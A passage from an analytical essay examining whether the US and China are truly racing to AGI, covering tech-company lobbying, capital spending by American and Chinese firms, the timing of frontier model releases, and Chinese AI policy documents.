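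A month's delay matters if leads last only weeks, but Zuckerberg's argument also requires that a lost lead be very hard to win back. Yet he describes an industry in which competitors copy breakthroughs within months. If that is so, an American company that fell behind for a month could catch up in the same way, and the delay would hurt its sales more than the country's place in the world.

One of his figures is also almost certainly wrong. Zuckerberg wrote that countries like China were bringing online more than a gigawatt of nuclear capacity "every other week", or at least 26 gigawatts a year. China's entire nuclear fleet in 2025, after more than thirty years of building, was roughly 60 gigawatts. His claim would have been sound if he had written about electricity of all kinds, which China has been adding much faster than the United States.

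Zuckerberg did offer a constraint on Meta. Its independent board will have the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them. If the board takes that power seriously, it may itself delay a model by a month.

### One premise, opposite requests

By 2025 nearly every large American AI company was telling Washington that the United States had to stay ahead of China. The companies disagreed about how to do that, most clearly about chips.

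| Company | How America stays ahead, in the company's account | Main requests | Commercial position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It reaches powerful AI first | Tighter controls on chip exports, soon | Buys chips; competes with Chinese developers |
| Nvidia | The world builds on American technology | Looser controls on chip exports | Sells chips and wants Chinese customers |
| OpenAI | It builds faster at home | Data centres, government use of AI, fewer copyright limits | Buys chips and data; sells to government |
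| Meta | It builds and releases faster | Power supplies, no rules that delay releases, continued chip controls | Buys chips; gives some models away |

Anthropic made the case for chip controls in a 2025 paper on the Diffusion Framework, a Biden-era rule that limited chip exports to most of the world. It estimated that powerful AI may emerge by 2027 and said that the first nation to develop it "will gain a decisive strategic advantage". Advocates of racing seldom use that phrase, which is Bostrom's, but here a leading developer used it in a request to the government. With 2027 so close, Anthropic argued that controls would do the most good now, while American chips were well ahead of Chinese ones, and that any delay would give China time to smuggle chips through third countries.

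Nvidia has called the export controls "misguided" and says that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". David Sacks, while he was the White House's AI adviser, argued that if Chinese companies cannot buy American chips, they will pay Chinese manufacturers to develop better ones, so it is safer to keep them dependent on Nvidia. He takes winning the race to mean that the world runs on American technology.

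Much of the disagreement is about whether there is a finish line and how near it is. If AGI arrives within a few years and gives its first owner lasting dominance, the United States can accept losing chip sales in the meantime. If AI spreads gradually through the economy, with no decisive moment, export controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected home market for years. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, doubt that the controls can stop frontier AI from spreading.

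Each company's belief also suits its business. When Nvidia cannot sell chips to China, Anthropic loses little and its Chinese competitors lose a great deal, while Nvidia loses a huge market. The AI Now Institute noted in 2025 that chip controls had made the race argument "a double-edged sword" for the industry, and that Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle were deeply unhappy with the controls.

A similar split opened in July 2026 over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Twenty-five organisations signed a letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", which argued that openness would do more than restriction to keep the United States ahead. Quartz (2026) reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Elon Musk supported open weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic wanted stricter oversight of the most powerful systems, partly for national security reasons. The Next Web (2026)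 remarked that Zuckerberg's vision of personal AI supports Meta's strategy as much as it challenges its rivals' strategies.

Anyone can download an open American model, including Chinese laboratories, so releasing one is a poor way to protect a lead of a few weeks in the race. Openness makes more sense if the aim is for the world to build on American models, which is what Nvidia means by winning.

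### A shield against regulation?

The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of large technology companies, argued in April 2023 that industry and national security figures used the idea of a race to oppose regulation, above all competition and privacy law. Its best evidence comes from the fight over antitrust bills. In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's second-in-command, said that people worried about the size of American companies should realise that Chinese ones "are not going to be broken up". In 2021 CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, published a paper that called four House bills a threat to national security. CCIA objected that one bill would restrict mergers by American companies but not by foreign rivals. Twelve former senior defence and intelligence officials soon signed a similar letter, and *Politico* found that all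 twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to big technology companies.

In 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce used the same argument against a federal privacy bill, warning that the bill could make American companies less competitive because the country was "in a global race with China". Responsible Statecraft, a foreign policy magazine, describes the argument as a shield against regulation and singles out Meta.

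These warnings generally assumed that Chinese companies faced no such rules, so regulating American companies would let China get ahead. AI Now points out that China was then tightening its data protection law and enforcing competition law against Alibaba and Tencent. Chinese regulation could have eased the fear of falling behind, but some speakers used it as another reason not to regulate, arguing that Americans should not imitate China. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, quotes one who cautioned against "adopting regulations that China has put in place".

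In 2025 the AI Now Institute added that what it called "AI arms race 2.0" brought companies direct investment and subsidies as well as relief from rules, because governments had come to treat the companies' progress as a national interest.

Some people who profit from the race argument probably believe it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing power and energy. Shortly afterwards he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. He profits if people act on his essay, but he is also betting on his own forecast, so he probably believes at least the part about how much computing power AI will need.

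Some companies also ask for rules that would bind them. Anthropic gave SB 1047 qualified support, and in 2026 it and OpenAI sought oversight that would cover their own models. Such rules can also benefit the companies that request them, since a large company can meet the cost of compliance more easily than a small one, and limits on open-weight models would hurt Meta more than OpenAI. The requests are still risky for the companies. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) describes two stories that governments had heard for years, one about dangerous AI and one about a race that America must win. It says that the clash between them had just "blown up in the faces" of policymakers, Anthropic and OpenAI.

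A claim can be true even when the speaker profits from it. Nvidia's interest in selling chips does not determine whether export controls speed up Chinese chipmaking, nor did Altman's interest in government money determine whether China had a secret AGI programme. Claims by people who stand to profit, such as Zuckerberg's nuclear figure, should be checked more carefully. Whether China is racing depends on its plans and spending, which American lobbyists have sometimes described inaccurately.

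Even if the premise is true, it does not settle the policy. The essay *Regulate or Compete?* accepts that the United States should stay ahead of China, but argues that the American lead and the risks of AI are both large enough to justify guardrails, even if those slow innovation somewhat. Someone who thinks the lead has since shrunk might reach a different conclusion, but they would need to estimate how much delay a particular rule causes. Slogans about letting China win do not include that estimate.

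### What lobbying documents can show about influence

Testimony, filings and advertisements establish what a company said, to whom, and what it wanted. Compared over time, they can also show a company using the same argument for unrelated ends. Meta has cited China in arguing against a break-up of the company, privacy rules, state AI laws and delays to model releases. When a company makes the same argument against each constraint it faces, it probably does so partly because it wants to avoid the constraint.

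They are much weaker evidence that the argument changed a decision. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". But the argument has not always worked. President Biden's 2021 order on competition rejected it directly, saying that the answer to foreign monopolies was not to tolerate domestic ones. OpenAI got much of what it wanted from the Action Plan but nothing on copyright, though it had used China to argue for both.

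Even when a government does what it was urged to do, it may have had other reasons. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, after Schmidt's commission had called for a fivefold increase. In the meantime, Russia had invaded Ukraine and OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and either event could have led the Pentagon to ask for more money even without the commission's recommendation.

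Anthropic and Nvidia both appeal to the race when they lobby on chips, but they want incompatible policies. Because they share the premise, it cannot explain why a government sides with one company over the other. It may instead have narrowed the debate, since two companies arguing over how to stay ahead leave little room for anyone who wants both the United States and China to slow down.

Companies can also gain influence without persuading anyone. Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, as did Altman personally. Michael Kratsios, a former managing director of Scale AI, became head of the White House science office, and Krishnan came from Andreessen Horowitz. An official who shared a company's view before taking office would support its requests whether or not the company mentioned China. To tell these routes to influence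 apart, a researcher would need drafts and internal memos from before and after the lobbying, but governments rarely release them while the people involved are still in office.

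## Spending and product releases: how companies set the pace

Companies pay for most AI development. Their accounts show how much they spend on computing power, and their release dates show when customers and rivals first see the results. These records show less about motives, but a company that fears a rival sometimes leaves other evidence of that fear, such as an internal alarm or an executive's remark on launch day.

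### What seven companies spend

Capital spending is money spent on assets that last for years. For technology companies, that now mostly means data centres and the chips inside them. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta at more than $210 billion between July and September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent together spent about $21 billion in the same quarter.

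| Company | Capital spending, July–September 2026 | What the company has said about its plans |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | About $220 billion in 2026, more in 2027 |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion in 2026, significantly more in 2027 |
| Microsoft | About $45 billion | $170 billion in 2026 |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion in 2026 |
| Tencent | $12.1 billion | Close to its 2026 peak through 2027 |
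| Alibaba | $7.5 billion | Heaviest in 2027 and early 2028, but long-term targets may fall |
| Baidu | $1.1 billion | New investment in 2027 where customers' demand justifies it |

The Microsoft figure is Fitzgerald's total minus the other three figures. The Chinese figures are converted at the exchange rate in Alibaba's results. Tencent's comes from 李 (2026), *腾讯再投814亿元加码AI，投入产出拐点何时出现？*; Alibaba's from 陈 (2026), *阿里最新财报*; and Baidu's from 凤凰网财经 (2026), *千亿市值互联网巨头，股价跌回五年前*.

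The ten-to-one ratio is rough. Amazon also builds warehouses, and only $51.1 billion of its spending went to its cloud division. Tencent's figure covers land, offices and intellectual property as well as computers, according to 东方财富网's *腾讯：第三季度资本开支达814.33亿元* (2026). The Chinese total also leaves out ByteDance, the private company behind TikTok. The *Financial Times* reported in December 2025 that ByteDance planned to spend 160 billion yuan in 2026, or about $6 billion a quarter. Even with ByteDance's planned spending added to the Chinese total, the four American companies spent nearly eight times as much. With private money included, the 2026 figures clearly show the opposite of what Alexandr Wang warned Congress about Chinese spending.

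Government budgets are small by comparison. The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, a category that includes drones, for the 2026 fiscal year. The four companies spent that much in about six days. In 2021 Eric Schmidt's commission proposed raising non-military federal AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026, which seemed very ambitious at the time. Meta alone now spends more than that in a quarter. China's national AI investment fund, which started in January 2025, has 60 billion yuan, while Tencent spent 81 billion yuan in three months. These comparisons leave out much of what governments do, such as offering cheap loans through state banks or subsidising electricity, and research grants serve a different purpose from data centres, but the gap is too wide for these differences to close it.

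More money does not guarantee better models. Amazon spends the most of the seven, yet in November 2026 the best-ranked models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing power from cloud companies, so part of what Amazon spends on data centres helps Anthropic, which is both its customer and a competitor. 陈 reported that Alibaba attributed its higher spending partly to more expensive chip components, so its computing power probably grew less than its spending did.

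Executives explain the spending to shareholders mainly by pointing to customers. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and tied the investment to growing demand for cloud services. Fitzgerald counted mentions of superintelligence in each company's results presentations and found none for Amazon or Google. Shareholders are not entirely convinced. Over the twelve months to September, the four companies' free cash flow, the cash left after investment, fell by 70% to about $62 billion. Alphabet then lost almost $500 billion in market value after publishing its results, according to InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026), but kept its spending forecast unchanged. It may have done so for reasons unrelated to China, either because it has more orders than it can fill or because it fears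 that customers it turns away will go to Amazon or Microsoft.

### ChatGPT and Google's "code red", 2022 to 2023

Google had a capable chatbot before ChatGPT existed. It announced LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in May 2021 but did not offer it to the general public. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and a million people signed up within five days. Three weeks later *The New York Times* reported that Google's management, fearing for the search business that earned most of its money, had declared a "code red", and that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had moved teams onto AI products. In January 2023 the newspaper reported that the company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had returned to review its AI plans.

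On 6 February Google announced its own chatbot, Bard. The next day Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, presented a version of its Bing search engine that used an OpenAI model. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google in an interview that he wanted people to know that "we made them dance". Google's advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope, and on 8 February Alphabet's shares lost about $100 billion in value. Bard opened to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March. In April Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, and in December it released Gemini, the merged group's first family of models.

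Several links in this chain are well documented. Google's managers changed what people worked on because of ChatGPT, and Nadella was openly trying to provoke a competitor. But the order of releases doesn't always show who was responding to whom. OpenAI disclosed that it had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before ChatGPT was out. It released the model on 14 March 2023, after Google announced Bard but before Google opened it to the public. Bard might have affected the release date, but not the decision to build the model.

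Chinese companies soon responded with chatbots of their own. Baidu confirmed Ernie Bot the day after Google announced Bard, and presented it on 16 March. At the launch, Baidu's founder, Robin Li, admitted that it was not perfect and said the company was presenting it because the market demanded it. Alibaba followed in April with Tongyi Qianwen, later shortened to Qwen. In these months the American companies were reacting to one another and the Chinese companies to an American product.

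Almost three years later OpenAI had a "code red" of its own. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and about two weeks later Sam Altman sent his staff a memo telling them to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and put off other projects, including advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's products, told reporters that the code red had helped but that the model had been in preparation for many months. Simo had some reason to play down the panic, but her account is plausible because a company can't build a new frontier model in three weeks, even if a rival's launch changes its employees' priorities overnight.

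### The releases of autumn 2026

A year later, the companies were releasing models even closer together. On 28 October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which only selected users could try, took first place on an index that combines several tests, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis (October 2026). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic, November 2026), and Fable took over first place. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was out by 17 November, when the research group Epoch AI (November 2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the two were roughly level. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. Artificial Analysis ranked it third and counted it as Google's fourth model in seven weeks (*Google continues to accelerate its release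 cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, November 2026).

Launches can come this close together without companies reacting to one another. If three companies each release a major model about every six weeks, launches will be two weeks apart on average, so a gap of nine or twelve days is unremarkable. A company with a nearly finished model may still bring its launch forward by a few days when a rival moves, but showing that would take evidence such as Altman's memo from the year before, or a launch date that changed after a competitor's announcement.

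OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after internal safety tests, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). Google made several releases in the same weeks, so rivalry does not determine every release date.

All three companies in this sequence are American, which is the best evidence for the claim that the real race at the frontier is domestic.

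### Google, Meta, Baidu and Alibaba

**Google** builds nearly everything it needs, including its own AI chips, data centres, the Gemini models and the products that use them, such as Search. It has also begun selling systems based on its chips. DeepMind has aimed at AGI since its founders started it in 2010, although Google's management gives shareholders more ordinary reasons for spending. Google led when its researchers published the transformer, fell behind as its managers watched OpenAI turn the idea into a product, and by October 2026 was briefly in front again. It has more to lose than a start-up, because an AI answer at the top of a search page can replace the ad clicks that pay for the page.

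**Meta** says that it wants to give everyone a personal superintelligence, which was the theme of Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay. Its main product toward that goal is Muse, a personal agent that carries out tasks for its user. Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up within a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, October 2026). Muse is expensive to run. Meta told investors that it expected to make the agent more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, and that it would not make a profit before then. None of the three best-ranked models in November was Meta's, so it is behind in model quality. It may be ahead of Anthropic in getting AI to ordinary people, since billions of people already use its apps.

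**Baidu** responded quickly to ChatGPT but has since fallen behind. It invested more than 100 billion yuan in AI between Ernie Bot's launch in March 2023 and late 2025, according to its finance chief in Yicai Global's *Chinese Internet Giant Baidu Turns Profits Into USD1.6 Billion Loss*. In November 2026 it released Ernie 5.5 Flash Preview, a model with 280 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training). 杨 (2026) also reports in *百度Q3财报* that Baidu's driverless taxis have reached 30 cities and covered more than 390 million kilometres. Its search business is shrinking, and monthly users of the Baidu app fell from 655 million to 604 million between the first and third quarters, according to 快马财媒's *AI收入首超53%股价却创出新低，百度还在替算力打工* (2026). In a September ranking of Chinese AI apps, ByteDance's Doubao came first with 419 million monthly users, and Baidu's new office assistant came tenth.

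Baidu, one of the four companies that journalists liked to name as competitors in the AI race, has said it will not try to lead in every kind of model. Asked about investment in November, its management said it would not blindly chase foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products, and would pay only for abilities that its main businesses need. It also wants customers to pay earlier so that it recovers its money sooner, according to DoNews' *百度：资本支出将严格聚焦于AI能力，AI云收入增速将保持在80%以上*. Baidu may be presenting as a choice what its finances require, since its advertising revenue has fallen by 22% in a year. It also makes its own chips, and told investors in February 2026 that it was preparing to list its chip unit, Kunlunxin, as a separate company.

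**Alibaba** has the most explicit plan for superintelligence of the four. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a three-stage roadmap at the company's cloud conference in September 2025. In the first stage, AI learns from the written record of human knowledge and learns to reason. In the second, which Wu thought the industry had entered, it uses tools and acts in the world to help people. In the third, it learns directly from the physical world, improves itself and surpasses people. Wu said AGI was certain to arrive and would be a starting point, with superintelligence as the final goal.

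In the speech, Wu expected perhaps five or six very large cloud platforms to remain in the world and wanted Alibaba's to be one of them. That is something like a finish line, but with several winners, which makes it closer to an innovation race than to a contest for a decisive strategic advantage. The targets Wu has given investors are also commercial and include more than $100 billion a year in cloud revenue from outside customers by 2030 and recovery of AI computing investments within three years, according to 饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*.

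证券时报's *股价巨震，阿里业绩出炉，AI、算力业务爆发* (2026) reports that Alibaba's current model, Qwen4-Max, has 2.4 trillion parameters. In Alibaba (2026), the company's results for the June quarter, Wu described its recent models as delivering "top-tier performance", though this is the company's opinion of its own products. Competition within China is tight. 腾讯's *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三个月及九个月业绩公布* (2026), Tencent's stock exchange filing, puts its new Hy4 model first among Chinese models on one ranking of AI agents in early November. Alibaba's AI laboratories and apps lost 10.5 billion yuan in the third quarter, triple the loss a year earlier, partly because the Qwen app costs more to run as people use it more. ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek are competing for the same users, so Alibaba has plenty of reasons to hurry apart from rivalry with the United States.

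### Cheap models that anyone can download

Chinese companies put pressure on American ones mainly through price. When a company releases an open-weight model, hosting firms compete to offer it, which pushes its price down towards the cost of chips and electricity. An American company that keeps its model closed can charge more only while customers find it noticeably better or easier to use.

Open-weight models have attractions besides price. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* adds that customers can run a downloaded model on their own machines and that nobody can revoke their access to it. These qualities became more valuable in June 2026, when Anthropic abruptly shut off its Fable 5 model for every user under an export control order. According to Rhodium Group, many businesses now send routine work to cheap open-weight models and pay for frontier models only for hard tasks.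 *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor are among the American companies using Chinese models.

Amazon responded to Chinese open-weight models by releasing an American alternative, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, December 2026) gives Amazon's own coding results. Ergo passed 65% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%, but Ergo cost a tenth as much, or about an eighth as much per solved task. A company with thousands of simple jobs would choose Ergo, while one whose engineers would have to find and repair each failure might not.

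The effect of this pressure on the pace of frontier development is less clear. If buyers can get last year's ability almost free, an American developer has to cut its prices or offer something the free models cannot yet do. Cutting prices leaves less money for research, which could slow the developer down, while offering something new means releasing better models sooner. American companies also undercut one another, so it is hard to tell how much of any price cut is due to Chinese competition. For example, Artificial Analysis found that Gemini 4 Neon matched Fable 5.2 as a coding agent at about half the cost per task, an advantage Google would have wanted over Anthropic even without Chinese competition.

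### What states still control

Governments have affected company plans most plainly by restricting chips. Rhodium Group finds that American export controls keep China's total AI computing power well below America's, and that Chinese developers repeatedly name this as what holds them back. Some smuggle chips, rent computing power abroad or train on the outputs of American models, but Washington could restrict each of these further. In November 2026 Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told investors that new export rules on computing power had made the company's supplies uncertain, and that it might lower its long-term construction targets and overall investment, as 饶 reported. Shareholders' impatience could have been another reason, since Alibaba had just spent 34 billion yuan more in cash than it brought in.

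Energy constrains the American side more. Rhodium Group calls power supply and transmission the main limits on new data centres outside China. A government can ease these limits by approving power stations and grid connections faster, which is why OpenAI and Meta asked for that. Governments also buy AI. Their purchases are small compared with the commercial market, but they can attach conditions that affect more than the purchases themselves. The House chairmen behind the November report want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work, which would give a company with government customers a reason to avoid those models. Beijing's "AI+" programme aims to spread AI through the whole economy, which does not require having the best model.

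Control over releases is the most direct of these powers. The US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June 2026 and let them return on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026). The models were unavailable for 19 days, a week longer than Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over its rivals that autumn. If leads are that short, a government can decide which company is ahead, at least for a month, by holding back one company's model, without spending anything.

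*The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, an article in *Foreign Affairs*, treats the big technology companies as contenders in their own right, with an interest in open world markets that neither Washington nor Beijing fully shares. This fits the record better than the idea that companies race on behalf of their countries. The pace at the frontier comes mostly from a few American companies that are afraid of one another. Governments can stop a release or make computing power scarce, and have done both, but so far they have been much better at slowing companies down than at speeding them up.

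Washington may also lose some of its influence over how much Chinese companies build. Alibaba plans to release its own Zhenwu V900 AI chip in the first quarter of 2027, and Wu expects the company's cash flow to turn positive in the second half of 2028 as its chip supply grows. Whether Washington's influence weakens depends on how good the chips are and how many Alibaba can make.

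## Chinese plans and statements: whether two states are running the same race

The United States and China are in a race to AGI only if both governments want to get there first. American lobbyists usually assume that Beijing does. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had warned about race language in 2018, disagrees. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Others reply that Beijing would be unlikely to announce such a race, or that a Chinese lead would be dangerous even if nobody in Beijing had planned it.

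### Two plans and an ambiguous phrase

The Chinese government has set out what it wants from AI in two main documents. The more detailed one is *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (AI+), which the State Council, China's cabinet, released on 26 August 2025. Its headline targets are about use. Smart devices and AI agents should pass 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and China should be a "smart society" by 2035. The measures cover science, industry, consumption, welfare, government and international cooperation, and are detailed enough to include crop breeding and childcare. Transformer points out that the document never mentions AGI or superintelligence.

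AI+ would still appeal to an official who wanted AGI, because it supports new model designs, more efficient training, AI chips and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. But local governments have picked up the adoption targets. Chongqing repeated the 90% figure in its plan, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), and added a goal of 250 billion yuan for the city's core AI industries. Targets like these give city officials good reason to put AI into factories and hospitals, but little reason to care who builds the first AGI.

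The second document is the People's Republic of China's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, from March 2026. Martin Chorzempa, an economist at the Peterson Institute in Washington, counted 52 mentions of AI in it, compared with six in the previous plan. His count is in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of comments by specialists. Only half a sentence of the plan is about AGI. In the English translation, a passage on algorithms mentions "actively exploring pathways towards general AI" after AI agents and robots. The passage gives no date, budget or responsible institution.

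The Chinese term 通用人工智能 is the usual translation of AGI, but it literally means something closer to "general-purpose AI". Johanna Costigan, who co-edited the DigiChina forum, explains that "general" in the Chinese term describes the tool's uses, while American definitions emphasise human-like intelligence. A program that drafts contracts and reads X-rays might be general-purpose without coming near human ability in most cognitive tasks. Specialists disagree on how to translate the phrase. Costigan uses "general-purpose AI", while Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, in the same forum, uses "artificial general intelligence".

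The rest of the plan has evidence for both readings. The next sentence pairs "general-purpose large language models" with models for particular industries, which supports the modest reading. But a list of frontier research projects includes a "brain-inspired general intelligence system", under brain science rather than AI, which sounds more ambitious. Costigan also notes that the government's annual work report for 2026 does not mention AGI. She infers that Beijing sees AGI as a worthwhile research goal some years away, which seems the most natural reading of the two texts together.

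Xi Jinping's own remarks are more competitive in tone. In April 2025 he led the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, in its first session on AI since 2018. "We must recognise the gaps and redouble our efforts," he said, according to Business Recorder, a Pakistani newspaper. CSET translated the official account, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). In CSET's summary, Xi stresses the importance of "superiority" in AI and the need for better domestic chips and software, but also calls for new laws and monitoring of risks. In the headline, officials are told to be self-reliant and "strongly oriented toward applications".

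At another session in January 2026, on future industries, Xi talked about using China's comparative advantages and making steady progress (CSIS, *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, 2026). In July he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in person. Ma, Feng and Liu, in *Chinese President Xi Jinping speaks at world AI conference* (2026), took his presence as a signal that AI had become a cornerstone of China's geopolitical strategy. *Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity* (2026), by the state broadcaster CCTV News, presented the speech as being about opportunities and governance for the whole world. Xi plainly wants China to be strong in AI and less dependent on America. That is compatible with a race to AGI, but he would want the same for cars or medicines.

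### The case that the race is a fiction

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, made the argument to a wider audience in The Wire China in 2025. They wrote that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, that the top leaders had not made it a national target, and that nobody had found signs of a Chinese Manhattan Project. They said the leaders wanted AI to help the economy move away from cheap exports. They accepted that there was a race to AGI, but said it was between American companies. The release dates of autumn 2026 fit that account well.

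Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Transformer that the Party has long asked what the technology can do for its economic, political and social goals "five years from now". China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. This comparison suggests a different idea of winning, because a country gains from electricity mostly by wiring its factories and much less from having built the first power station.

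The other main argument is about money. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer that says it is pursuing AGI, has raised around $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Comparing these companies exaggerates the gap between the two countries, since Alibaba spends nearly four times Zhipu's total funding in a single quarter. Still, the four biggest American spenders spend several times as much as their Chinese counterparts.

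Transformer adds that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, a step the publication considers necessary for any serious state-led attempt at AGI. But the Five-Year Plan continues work on a national computing network, as Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China explains in the DigiChina forum. The network is meant to waste fewer chips by pooling resources and sending jobs to underused data centres. Training a frontier model usually requires many chips close together, so such a network is a poor substitute for one very large site. However, the plan also calls for feasibility studies of ultra-large clusters, which could be used for that training.

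Much of the published case comes from a small group of people. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote the paper, co-wrote the Wire China article and contributed to the study behind the Transformer article. Two of the three members of Rendall's team had already written in *Against racing to AGI* that they did not think a race to AGI was under way. The agreement among these works is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, though Sheehan and Costigan reach similar conclusions by following Chinese policy directly.

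China's priorities may also reflect its shortages of chips and capital. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Transformer that Chinese developers were "racing along other axes", namely efficiency, adoption and physical integration, because of industry constraints as well as Beijing's policy. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, said that relying entirely on computing power would make little sense for laboratories with fewer chips and less capital. If so, low spending is weak evidence of what China would do with plenty of chips. Spending on data centres may also be an incomplete measure of China's effort, since some prominent Chinese scientists think AGI will need a body and experience of the physical world. They include Zhu Songchun, who leads a Beijing institute devoted to general AI.

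### The case that China is racing, or soon could be

Several Chinese companies openly want AGI. It is the stated aim of DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and of the heads of Zhipu and Alibaba. Alibaba's Eddie Wu sees it as a step towards superintelligence. Charles Sun of Yale writes in the DigiChina forum that the state does not direct firms to build specific models, but makes it profitable for them to follow national priorities. DeepSeek can therefore pursue AGI even though AI+ does not include it.

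The answer also depends on whether people apply the same test to both countries. In the United States, companies supply most of the ambition and nearly all the money. If that is enough to say the United States is racing, Liang's and Wu's ambitions should count for China. But if racing requires a government's commitment, it is also doubtful that the United States is racing. Rendall and colleagues observe that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, which a government determined to reach AGI first would be unlikely to do.

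The drive for domestically made chips is the most concrete part of Chinese policy. Triolo finds the new plan sharper and more concerned with security than its predecessor, which the government wrote before the American controls. Sun reports that the Ministry of Finance has proposed giving domestic products a 20% price advantage when public bodies compare bids. Subsidies have reportedly halved electricity costs at some data centres that use Chinese AI processors. Zhipu adapted its models to Chinese chips before the government had finished the plan, because compatibility had become a practical requirement for public contracts.

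Any country under an embargo would want its own chips, whether for hospitals, weapons or AGI, so this policy does not show which of these Beijing cares about most. But it makes a later change of course easier, because China would already have more of the equipment it needed.

Beijing's secrecy makes its intentions even harder to judge. Xinhua's report is the most extensive public account even of the 2025 Politburo session, as an earlier DigiChina *Forum* noted. A leadership that had decided to seek a decisive strategic advantage would have good reason to keep that out of a published plan. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites two other possible signs, but neither is strong evidence. The first is a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, which a government might do because it worried about trade secrets or arrests abroad.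 The second is the Bank of China's announcement of 1 trillion yuan for AI. That is about $150 billion, less than the four American companies spent between July and September 2026.

A secret programme on the American scale would also be hard to hide, because it would need huge numbers of scarce chips and a lot of electricity, and well-known researchers would probably stop publishing. Rendall and colleagues do not yet see secrecy or technology controls like those of the nuclear arms race. Chinese laboratories, with the government's encouragement, still let anyone download many of their strongest models, which would be strange if the government saw AI as a decisive weapon.

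The small gap between models is more worrying for those who want to wait and see, because a country a few months behind might take the lead before its rivals understood that it was trying. If it were ten years behind, it could decide to race without alarming anybody. oiip describes a "rubber-band dynamic" in which open-source models keep catching up with the frontier within months. This shows that Chinese developers are capable, but not that their government wants to overtake anyone, since a company can stay close by copying.

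Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence will bring a decisive economic and military advantage. He writes that China "isn't at all out of the game yet" and expects the Communist Party to recognise the importance of AGI. If the two countries are then level, he thinks each will neglect safety for fear that the other will finish first. He therefore wants the United States and its allies to race now for a "healthy lead". They could later give up part of that lead to spend more time making AI safe, and could use it to negotiate international controls from a position of strength.

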